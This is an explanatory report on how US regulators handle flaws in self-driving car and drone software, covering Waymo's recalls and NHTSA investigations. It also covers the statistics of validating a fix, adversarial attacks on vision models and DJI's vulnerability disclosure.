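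NHTSA was running several other investigations of Tesla's software at the same time. Electrek counted three concurrent cases about FSD in March 2026. On 3 September, the day Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi began carrying paying passengers, the agency opened an inquiry into how the company had certified a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency opened this inquiry without waiting for a crash, which shows that it can act early when it knows what to look for.

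### Whether NHTSA would notice a misled model

Suppose a car with driver assistance runs a stop sign because someone has put stickers on the sign, and hits another car. If no airbag goes off and nobody goes to hospital, the maker has no duty to report the crash. If the crash is more serious, the maker must report it, but only after learning of it. Unless the car transmitted its data or the owner mentioned the driver assistance, it may look as if the driver ignored the stop sign.

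By then the evidence may be gone. NHTSA justifies its five-day deadline partly by the risk of losing information, but a vandal can peel off a sticker in seconds and a road crew may replace the sign the next morning. Ford took weeks to learn of its two fatal crashes, and after that long an investigator would have little hope of finding such evidence. The best remaining evidence would be the car's video, if the car had saved it. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA demands this kind of footage for every relevant crash.

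Someone would also have to notice a pattern in the crashes. In the previous section's invented example of 500,000 cars, 50 altered signs cause one crash each year. That fleet would take four years to have four crashes, the number after which NHTSA opened the visibility case. Some of the four might be too minor to report, and the rest would be scattered among more than 30,000 reports about other crashes. Glare and fog, by contrast, affect many drivers and are easy to mention in a report.

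The chances are much better with robotaxis. In the same example, they would crash 20 times as often, so a fleet would have four crashes in less than three months. The operator must also report less serious crashes, and its vehicles usually record and transmit more data. NHTSA would probably learn of the problem sooner, though only because more people had been in crashes.

A warning system like the one in the visibility case, which is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see properly, wouldn't help much either. A camera may have a clear view of an altered sign and the model may still misread it with high confidence, so nothing would trigger an alert to the driver.

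Owners can report errors that don't cause a crash. In a separate investigation of FSD's traffic violations, which occur most often at intersections, NHTSA cites owner complaints as well as crash reports. An owner whose car runs a stop sign might complain, but probably wouldn't know that someone had altered the sign. The complaint could still help NHTSA find a car that is bad at recognising stop signs in general.

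Anyone, including a researcher who already knows about a flaw, can petition NHTSA directly to investigate it. By law, the agency should decide within 120 days whether to do so. In September 2026, someone filed a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis were exceeding the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries, but the agency opened a file on 9 October to evaluate the petition.

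NHTSA may still reject the petition. Lee-Jones (2026), in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, reports that the agency turned down a different petition covering an estimated 2.2 million Teslas. It found no evidence that the alleged electronics flaw had caused the incidents it reviewed. A researcher with an altered stop sign would have the opposite problem, because she could demonstrate the flaw but might not be able to point to a single incident on the road.

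Her best argument would be a test that NHTSA can repeat. She could submit the test results she would send to the maker, and offer to send the altered sign's design separately to keep it out of a public file. NHTSA tested Teslas itself after the Autopilot update, so it could run her trials on a closed track without waiting for a crash.

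## How driving software is recalled and how a fix is checked

Waymo can update its whole robotaxi fleet within days, and in one case it finished the repair two weeks before deciding to issue a recall. Checking that a repair worked takes far longer. Waymo updated its cars in November 2025 to stop them from driving past school buses, but most of the violations NHTSA later identified happened after that update.

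### From the first incident to the report

A US recall formally starts when the maker decides one is needed, and the maker then has five working days to report to NHTSA. At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee can order a software fix or keep the cars off certain roads, while the Safety Board decides whether to issue a recall.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school bus problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

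The flood recall followed a single incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company that same day restricted its service at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

The construction zone recall came after two groups of incidents. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at recognising closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

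| | School buses | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall number | 25E084 | 26E026 | 26E035 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First incident listed | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Recall decision | 2 December 2025 | 24 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Report to NHTSA | 10 December 2025 | 1 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Software fix on every car | 17 November 2025 | Still in development on 6 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |

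The five-day reporting deadline did little to speed up the school bus recall. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and its Field Safety Committee ordered a fix on 30 October, but the five days started only when its Safety Board made its decision 33 days later. Waymo spent part of that time comparing its cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. The comparison is relevant to whether a risk is unreasonable, but the delay also shows how much control a maker has over when the deadline starts.

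The report is dated six working days after the decision. This doesn't prove that Waymo was late, because the date may belong to a later version. For example, Waymo's flood report is dated 6 May, but NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), records a report on 1 May.

A maker can file a recall report before it has a fix, as Waymo did for the flooded roads, but NHTSA then requires an amended report that describes the fix. In the first version of *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo promised little more than "software improvements" for construction zones. In the amended version of 2 July, it said the new software recognises these zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo had also changed how it tracks planned roadworks and how its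 remote staff can help a car that enters them.

Waymo didn't say in any of these reports whether it had retrained a model or rewritten a rule. It left the field for the cause of the defect blank in all three, although it explained the school bus error elsewhere. Two of the recalls don't seem to be about perception, since the cars had detected the floodwater in one and had stopped or begun to stop for the buses in the other. An outsider therefore can't tell from the filings how well retraining fixes defects.

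### Why each report gives 100%

In all three reports, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran software that could make the same error, even if a particular car never had.

Waymo chose which cars to recall based on their software and capabilities. The school bus recall covers cars that could operate without a driver and ran releases from 20 August up to, but not including, 5 November 2025. The construction zone recall covers only cars that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo describes 13 incidents in its report on the construction zone recall, so even if each involved a different car, only about one recalled car in 300 had made one of the errors described.

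To calculate an error rate, NHTSA would also need to know how often the cars came across construction zones, and the form has no field for that.

### Notices and progress reports for a company's own fleet

In an ordinary recall, the maker has to notify owners by letter. It sends NHTSA a draft at least five days before mailing the letter. Within five days of sending the final letter and any notices to dealers, it sends NHTSA copies of those too. It then reports its progress every quarter for two years and once a year for three more.

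Most of this is unnecessary when the maker owns every car. Waymo owned its cars and knew which software each one ran, so it sent no letters and didn't have to trace owners or wait for them to act. A year after the Jeep recall, by contrast, about one vehicle in five still lacked the update.

The download accounts for only part of this difference. A carmaker that updates customers' cars wirelessly must still write to the owners, and some may delay installing the update. Waymo's cars can also need to go to a workshop. In March 2026, Jaguar Land Rover's *High Voltage (HV) Battery Pack Assembly Thermal Overload* (2026) gave technicians instructions for a battery recall on 2021 I-PACEs with Waymo's self-driving system.

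A letter to a vehicle's owner normally reaches the person most at risk, but with a robotaxi the people at risk are passengers, other road users and, in the school bus case, children. These rules don't require Waymo to write to any of them, so they have to rely on NHTSA's website or the news.

Progress reports are also less useful here. They show how many vehicles have received the remedy, which for Waymo reaches 100% almost immediately, so five years of reports are unnecessary to confirm that. A count of how often the updated cars repeated the error would be far more informative. The start of the reporting period is unclear too, because NHTSA counts from the quarter in which the maker notifies purchasers, and Waymo's cars have no purchasers.

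### Whether a download is a recall

The word "recall" can mislead, because most people think of a recall as a trip to the workshop. Tesla's Elon Musk complained in 2023 that the word was outdated for an over-the-air update. When Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, Hogan told readers in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that the taxis would stay on the road. The word may also make a company that often repairs its software look worse than one that leaves flaws alone, and owners who keep getting letters about updates they already have may stop reading the letters.

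The legal duties that come with a recall matter more than the word "recall." The company must put a description of the defect, a history of its decisions and a completion date on the public record, and NHTSA can later check the repair against them. Hyundai and Kia had no such reporting duties when they offered their anti-theft update as a service campaign.

NHTSA clearly wanted the school bus update to be a recall. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo finished installing the update, the head of the agency's defects office asked the company whether it had developed a suitable fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later. The company called the recall voluntary, which is true in that NHTSA hadn't ordered it.

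Lawmakers could rename this kind of recall a "safety update" and keep all the duties that come with it. That would clear up most of the confusion without letting makers fix dangerous flaws in secret.

### How many recalls Waymo has had

Waymo's filings show six recalls of its driving software between May 2025 and November 2026. Totals vary between news reports, so the filings are a safer source for the count.

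| Filed | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responding wrongly to people directing traffic |

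Waymo also issued two recalls in 2024, for a total of eight. These recalls are easy to miscount because Waymo filed two on the same day in November and several versions of the June report under one number. The battery recall also covers Waymo's cars, but it is Jaguar's recall.

The May 2025 recall also came after the repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists as affected all software older than a release from November 2024, six months before the filing.

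The number of recalls says little about whether Waymo is safer than its competitors, since close monitoring tends to lead to more of them.

### School buses after the update

Waymo learned of 12 traffic citations linked to the error, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passings. According to The Robot Report, the district's lawyer wrote that five of them happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some or all of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, because Waymo took from 5 to 17 November to install it on the whole fleet.

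The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused because it considered its fixes sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update was complete, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives a different cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

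The update may therefore have corrected the error Waymo described without preventing every illegal passing. Waymo's recall addressed cars moving off because the software treated them as blocking a priority vehicle. NHTSA investigated a much broader problem, including any passing while the stop arm was out. A parent in Austin would care about the broader problem, but a maker can truthfully report that it has completed a remedy for the narrower one.

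On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

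The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between the update and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, for example, most would have happened after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters.

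Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March is also hard to assess, because schools are closed for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and acts on it. Neither side has published how many buses the cars encountered, which outsiders would need to compare the two periods.

The safety board was still investigating the Austin incidents in November 2026. NHTSA is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. It opened that case, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), after a mandatory crash report.

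More incidents also followed the construction zone remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026 but had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo filed a new recall for closed lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The reports don't establish whether the June update failed or the new incidents had another cause.

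### How much testing proves a fix

Waymo began installing the school bus update six days after deciding to release it. The company reported "successful validation" but not the number of tests. A simple calculation can roughly estimate how many would be enough.

Suppose an updated car has a probability *p* of illegally passing a stopped school bus at each encounter, independent of the others. The chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So if testers see no failures in *n* encounters, they can set a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

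To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. The last column of the table applies each bound to a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars. If each car meets one stopped school bus a day for 180 school days, the fleet has 540,000 encounters a year.

| Clean encounters | Upper bound on failure rate | Illegal passings a year at that rate |
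|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5,400 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 540 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 54 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 5 |

Even 30,000 encounters without a failure would not rule out as many as 54 illegal passings a year. A single failure during the test would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of encounters, so the company would then need about 47,000 encounters to support the same claim.

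A test track is too slow for this, since 30,000 runs at 100 a day would take 300 days. The hypothetical fleet would meet that many buses in ten school days, but the company would first have to install the new software on every car, and the test would take place around children. Simulation can cover that many encounters before the software is installed, but its results are only as good as its imitation of real streets. A sensible company would use simulation and a track first, then update a few cars and watch them closely before updating the rest. Waymo installed its update in stages.

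Real encounters are rarely independent. A car that correctly passes the same bus stop every morning for a month provides much less evidence than 30 cars that each correctly pass a different stop. The company also has to notice every failure. In the first known school bus incident, the car slowed to 5 mph before driving on. Nobody issued a citation, and Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring.

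Each new software release also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Waymo had long designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, but they began passing school buses in this way only after the company changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. Tests around school buses a month earlier would have gone well and failed to predict how the next version behaved.

NHTSA has asked for much of the information needed for this calculation. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent the day after Waymo's recall decision, asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of every incident, all relevant test results and an explanation of the software's decisions. With the number of encounters and a complete list of failures, investigators could calculate the failure rate before and after the update.

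### When someone chooses the input

The 3/*n* rule works only if the test encounters resemble those the cars will meet later. An attacker can break that condition by choosing the input most likely to cause a failure.

Suppose only one in a million possible sticker designs makes a driving model misread a stop sign. Testers who try 30,000 designs at random have a 97% chance of seeing no failures. They could correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But an attacker who finds the bad design can put it on every sign, and the model may misread most of them. With more random tests, the testers could rule out lower average failure rates, but they would still learn little about the worst case.

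The same mathematics can still help show whether a fix improved a model's detection of one particular altered sign. If the model missed that sign half the time before the fix, ten clean runs afterwards would be strong evidence of improvement, because an unchanged model would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten clean runs. Those runs would still be consistent with the model missing the sign up to about one time in four. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 clean runs, and even these would provide no assurance about a different design.

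For a better check, the maker can keep some altered signs out of the training data and use them only for testing. It can also hire independent testers to look for new failures, and publish how long they searched and what access they had. If a skilled team finds nothing in three months, an attack is probably difficult, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from that result, so NHTSA would have to judge how thorough the search was.

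### Choosing a remedy

A maker that can't prove a driving model is fixed can still reduce the danger in other ways, each with its own costs.

| Remedy | Main cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Collecting examples and repeating the tests | Other behaviour may get worse, and some errors usually remain |
| Written rule | Design and testing | The rule may be wrong in unusual situations |
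| Second sensor | New hardware, if the car lacks it | The car needs a way to resolve disagreements |
| Restricted operation | Lost journeys and longer routes | Dangers outside the restricted area remain |
| Warning | Very little | Drivers may ignore it, and a robotaxi has no driver |
| Switching the feature off | Lost income, or a feature that customers paid for | People may use a more dangerous alternative |

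Of these options, only retraining improves what the model has learned, so it is usually worth trying for an error that occurs in ordinary driving. It is a poor emergency measure because retesting takes time.

A written rule is quicker and easier to check. For example, a rule could keep a car stopped until a school bus folds its stop arm, regardless of what a remote assistant says. That would have prevented the January passing in Austin, provided the car's sensors had detected the arm. But a strict version could leave a robotaxi stuck beside a broken-down bus, blocking an ambulance behind it. Waymo's original design was meant to avoid this kind of obstruction.

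For altered stop signs, the rule could be the map check mentioned earlier. The map would have to be kept up to date, because a car that relies on an old map might brake for a sign the city has removed. Adding a second sensor such as lidar to cars already on the road would require every owner to visit a workshop, and lidar is little help in reading a sign.

Restricting where the cars go was Waymo's fastest remedy. It took effect on the day of the flood incident and required no change to the model. It suits dangers that a company can predict, such as heavy rain or planned roadworks, but not an unannounced police roadblock or a sign altered overnight. The measures taken after the Phoenix incidents also didn't prevent the Bay Area incidents a month later, when cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones.

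A warning makes sense for driver assistance if it is specific, such as telling the driver to watch for stop signs because the car may miss them. A warning alone is a weak remedy for a frequent or sudden error, because it relies on the same inattentive drivers who make the error dangerous. Waymo's remote assistants do part of a supervising driver's job, but the January incident shows that they can make mistakes too.

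Switching the feature off is the surest way to stop its errors, and it is often the right choice for a serious flaw with no tested repair. But a driver without assistance may drift out of the lane, and a passenger who can't get a robotaxi may travel with a worse driver. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. That is a reasonable argument against withdrawing the whole service over one flaw, but a much weaker one against Austin's request to keep the cars off the road only while children were getting on and off school buses.

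## How drone flaws are reported and fixed

No US agency runs a recall system for consumer drones like the one NHTSA runs for cars. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order repairs to the few drones it has certified. For most other drones, it can only demand notice of certain defects or withdraw permission for some flights, so the maker decides whether to fix a flaw. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, has fixed serious software vulnerabilities after researchers reported them. But no drone maker appears to have announced a fix to a trained model after researchers used deceptive inputs to make it fail.

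### Who can order a repair

The FAA's strongest tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order. Under part 39 of its regulations, the FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft and expects others of the same design to have or develop it. A flaw in an AI model shared by aircraft of the same design would easily meet the second requirement.

A directive binds the aircraft's operators, who break the law if they fly without making the required inspection or repair. Part 39 doesn't require the manufacturer to pay for the work. In a car recall, the maker must repair the car for free, but the owner can usually ignore the recall letter and keep driving. The FAA's approach is better at keeping machines with dangerous, unrepaired flaws out of use.

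However, this system depends on a type certificate, which very few drones have. Matternet's M2 delivery drone received one in 2022. Most commercial pilots fly under part 107, which covers drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg) and requires no type certificate. The pilot must check that the drone is safe before each flight but cannot inspect a trained model.

Two other FAA rules place duties on the makers of uncertified drones. The Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location. Under section 89.515, a maker that learns of a defect that breaks the Remote ID requirements has 15 days to notify the FAA and the public. Section 89.520 gives the same duty to makers of add-on broadcast modules. This duty would cover a defect that makes a drone transmit the wrong serial number, but not one that makes it crash while still broadcasting correctly.

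The rule on flying over people comes closer to covering a model flaw. It limits how badly drones in Categories 2 and 3 may injure someone they hit. Those drones must also have no exposed blades that could cut skin and no safety defects. Sections 107.120 and 107.130 require the maker to have a process for telling the FAA and the public about any defect that stops the drone from meeting these requirements. A tracking model that steers a drone into bystanders could reasonably count as a safety defect, although the FAA doesn't appear to have applied the term to a trained model.

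| Drone | Maker's duty | FAA's main power |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | Report certain serious failures, normally within 24 hours | Order operators to inspect or repair it |
| Subject to Remote ID production rules | Announce Remote ID defects within 15 days (section 89.515) | Withdraw its acceptance of the design (section 89.540) |
| Approved for flight over people in Category 2 or 3 | Announce defects that break the category's requirements (sections 107.120 and 107.130) | Withdraw its acceptance of the design (section 107.160) |
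| 250 grams or less | Generally no notice duty under these rules | Act against unsafe flying |

Withdrawing acceptance puts commercial pressure on a maker, but owners lose flights they bought the drone to make. The withdrawal also doesn't oblige anyone to repair the drone.

The FAA receives less information about crashes than NHTSA does. Under section 107.9, the pilot must report a crash within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. The maker of an uncertified drone has no similar duty, and the pilot may not know that a model misread something.

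### The consumer regulator and GoPro's Karma

Drones are sold alongside cameras and headphones, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the obvious agency to fill this gap. The maker of an ordinary household product must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a defect could create a substantial hazard. The CPSC can order the maker to repair the product, replace it or refund the price.

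The Consumer Product Safety Act excludes aircraft, and aviation law defines an aircraft as any device designed to fly. Read literally, this puts even a small camera drone and its parts outside the Consumer Product Safety Commission's power. The exclusion makes sense for an airliner, which the FAA certifies and can ground with a directive, but much less for a consumer drone that the FAA has never certified.

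A drone maker can still recall a product, as GoPro did with its Karma drone. GoPro began selling the Karma on 23 October 2016 and recalled about 2,500 of them on 8 November, after a few lost power in flight. GoPro said it was working with the CPSC and the FAA, and it reported no injuries or property damage. It asked owners to return the drones for a full refund instead of waiting for a repair. GoPro traced the fault to the latch that held the battery in place, and resumed sales with a new design in February 2017.

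GoPro's recall was a typical recall of a faulty part. Engineers found a single cause they could see and test, and the company knew that every drone sold might have it. GoPro could also afford refunds because the drone had been on sale for only 16 days. Refunding a product that has sold in the millions would cost far more, but when the flaw is in a trained model, a refund means the maker doesn't have to prove that retraining worked.

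### Sixteen flaws in DJI drones

Software flaws in drones are usually reported through coordinated disclosure instead. Researchers in Bochum and Saarbrücken, Germany, found 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*. They tested three models of different sizes, later reproduced the results on the newer Mavic 3, and found vulnerabilities in all four.

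Some of the flaws could let an attacker change a drone's serial number, avoid the tracking that authorities rely on, or override the restrictions that keep drones away from airports and prisons. The team could also make drones crash in mid-air.

The researchers told DJI about the flaws before publishing, and DJI fixed them. When the university announced the findings on 2 March 2023, it wrote only that DJI had taken steps towards fixing the flaws. It corrected the announcement the next day to make clear that DJI had finished fixing them.

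The university's announcement mentions no recall and no action by a regulator. A car that a stranger could disable on the motorway would at least be considered for a recall, as the Jeep was. Unlike a carmaker running a recall, DJI had no duty to count how many owners installed the update, so nobody outside the company can say how many drones stayed vulnerable.

The team also found that DJI's drones broadcast their own positions and their pilots' without encryption. This is harder to call a flaw, at least in the United States, because the Remote ID rule requires drones to broadcast similar information publicly. Pilots may reasonably object to the rule because it lets strangers know where they are standing.

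### The dispute over DJI's bounty

DJI's relations with researchers started badly. In August 2017 it launched a bug bounty with rewards of $100 to $30,000 (Meyer, 2017, *Drone-Maker DJI Wants You to Find Its Weak Spots*). Four days later the researcher Kevin Finisterre contacted the company about encryption keys it had left exposed online. Finisterre said DJI had told him the bounty covered this problem (Synek, *Security researcher gives up $30,000 bug bounty*).

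The two sides then disagreed over the terms, and Finisterre gave up the $30,000 and accused DJI of threatening him with legal action. DJI replied that he had refused standard terms that would have protected confidential data and given the company time to fix flaws before publication.

DJI had a fair reason to want confidentiality, since the exposed keys could have helped an intruder reach customers' data. But the company opened the programme before deciding what it would cover and what researchers would have to sign.

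By February 2025 the programme's terms dealt with much of this problem. DJI granted researchers limited authorised access under the federal hacking law, waived copyright claims and promised to tell others if a researcher had followed the rules. The July 2025 terms no longer contain these promises. DJI still authorises testing that follows its rules, but this protects researchers less than an explicit waiver would.

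### What DJI accepts today

DJI's current bug bounty covers the company's websites, apps and any hardware that still gets security updates. It excludes products once that support ends, though people may keep flying them for years. DJI pays at least 350 yuan (about $50) for a valid report. It aims to fix low-severity flaws within 180 business days and all others within 90, with exceptions for difficult cases, such as those involving hardware constraints.

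DJI's published guidelines and terms don't mention trained models or sensor manipulation, but the guidelines don't exclude such flaws, so a researcher who has misled a drone's tracking could still submit a report. She would struggle to give the root cause and the specific module affected, as the form asks, because often nobody can locate the cause of a model's error. DJI also asks for evidence of harm to data confidentiality, system integrity or service availability. A flaw that lets someone lure a drone into a crash arguably harms system integrity, but DJI clearly wrote the criteria for computer intrusions.

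DJI requires a working demonstration from researchers, and a video of repeated flights is enough. The company rejects purely theoretical reports and unverified AI-generated analysis. A researcher who has three or more such reports rejected is suspended for 90 days, and one who persists faces a permanent ban.

Before publishing details of a flaw, a researcher must get DJI's written permission, submit a full draft and wait at least 30 days after DJI has completely fixed it. If DJI took all 90 business days, she would wait about five months from the start of that period, compared with CERT/CC's standard 45 days. As under GM's terms, a partial fix could leave her waiting indefinitely.

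The July 2025 terms also forbid telling any third party about a flaw without DJI's consent, except when the law requires disclosure. No law requires an independent researcher to report flaws to the FAA, so the exception probably wouldn't cover a voluntary warning to the agency.

DJI's recent rewards have been modest. From April to July 2025, ten researchers reported 16 flaws that DJI resolved, and they received a little over $1,000 in total, according to DJI's *[DBBP25-02] April to July 2025 Bounties Announcement* (2025). That is roughly $65 per flaw. The flaws may have been minor, but rewards of this size won't pay for weeks of test flights.

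DJI's *External Product Security Officer Program* gives invited researchers money to buy a product and normally two months to test it. This would suit work on trained models, which takes many trials. However, DJI invites only people who have already made useful reports through its bounty, and they must keep all findings confidential until DJI approves publication.

### Drones that researchers have misled

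Researchers have published far fewer tests of misled drones than of misled cars. The clearest case is in *FlyTrap* (2025), which describes tests of three consumer drones that use a camera to follow a person: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and a HoverAir drone. The researchers used an adversarial input to make each drone fly too close. The Neo and the HoverAir crashed, and the Mini 4 Pro came close enough for the researchers to shoot it with a net.

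These results are stronger evidence than a laboratory score because the team tested finished products without access to their internal workings. But three products are too few to show how common the weakness is. Even the design that transferred best between models did so in only 18.2% of transfer tests, so a design that works against one drone may not work against another.

All three drones weigh less than 250 grams in their standard form, so the two notice rules would generally not apply to them. They also lack the type certificate that an airworthiness directive requires, and the CPSC has no authority over aircraft. If the makers did nothing, it is hard to name a US agency that could make them repair the tracking model. A drone this light is unlikely to kill anyone, which is a sensible reason for less strict rules, but its owner still loses the drone and a bystander could be hurt.

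A later study, *Banshee* (2026), found a different weakness that let an attacker switch a commercial drone's tracking system from its intended target to another one. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in simulation and also worked on a real drone flying low in a confined area. A drone that switches targets might simply spoil a film, but it could also follow a stranger or lose sight of someone a rescue team is trying to find.

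The researchers told the vendor about the flaw before publication and promised to withhold full details until mitigations were available. They also called for improvements to the stabilised camera mount, the combination of sensors and the tracking software. If the mount has to change, a software update can't fully fix the flaw, and owners might need something closer to the Karma recall.

Neither DJI nor HoverAir appears to have announced a fix for the weakness described in *FlyTrap*, and no mitigation for the one described in *Banshee* seems to be public. The makers may have changed their models without announcing it, since drone software updates often contain unexplained improvements. Owners can't tell whether a weakness has been fixed this way, so anyone who relies on automatic following should keep the drone in sight and be ready to take over.

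### The proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

US operators currently need special permission for most drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's proposed part 108 would make these flights routine and give makers of the drones used for them more safety duties than makers of ordinary consumer drones have.

Under the proposal, a maker would declare that its drone meets accepted standards instead of obtaining a full type certificate. It would also have to monitor the drones in service and address unsafe conditions by issuing safety directives to operators. These duties resemble a car recall much more than anything in part 107 does. Monitoring would be particularly useful for trained models, because a maker with data from thousands of flights could notice that its landing model often fails on wet roofs, even if no single operator saw a pattern.

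Section 108.875 of the proposal, on cybersecurity, would require protection against unauthorised electronic interference with the drone's systems and networks. This would cover the DJI vulnerabilities that let an attacker crash a drone, but not an altered object in front of the camera, which involves no electronic interference. A maker could therefore satisfy the section with a drone that is easy to mislead, and the FAA would have to rely on the duties to monitor the drone and correct unsafe conditions.

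The outcome of the debate over right of way could make good perception even more important. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, explains that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to these drones, with exceptions such as near airports. This would let a drone avoid most traffic by listening for radio signals instead of recognising every aircraft by camera. But a pilot may not see a small drone in time to give way, and the drone won't avoid an aircraft that isn't broadcasting if it can't detect it some other way.

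The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, about 11 months after Congress's deadline. The law gave it 16 months from then to issue a final rule, so the new deadline is 7 December 2026. The rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December. The final text may differ from the proposal. The rule wouldn't help the owner of a small drone that follows her down a ski slope, because she isn't flying it beyond her own sight.

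### Whether foreign-made drones can still get updates

A maker needs permission to change a drone, even to fix a flaw. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorises products that use radio, including nearly all drones. It also keeps a Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. On 22 December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. It has since exempted some, including toy drones.

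The listing blocks authorisation of new models. Models that the FCC had already authorised can still be imported and sold, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), and owners can keep flying them. But in October 2025 the FCC had adopted rules that barred changes to listed equipment, including software changes. Together, the two measures would have stopped security updates to drones that Americans already owned, leaving known vulnerabilities in place.

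The FCC avoided this with a waiver in January 2026, initially for one year. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), published on 8 May, extends it until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver covers drones that the FCC authorised before the listing and allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to US consumers. The FCC's examples include patches for vulnerabilities and updates that keep a drone compatible with new operating systems.

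A retrained tracking model that no longer steers a drone into obstacles should qualify because it reduces harm. The May notice also allows some larger changes that affect the radio performance the FCC originally approved, but the maker must test these and report them to the FCC. Retraining a vision model normally wouldn't affect radio performance. The waiver doesn't cover new drone models, and DroneDJ (2026) describes it as breathing room for operators.

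It is not entirely clear whether DJI itself can keep sending security updates. In July 2026 the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) began requiring companies named on the list to apply for recertification whenever they modify a product. Drones listed only because of where they were made are exempt, but DJI is also listed by name, through a defence law that Congress passed in 2024. In the same order, the FCC wrote that the waiver remains in effect and that routine security updates are not prohibited changes. The most natural reading is that DJI can keep sending them, but a clear statement about named companies would help.

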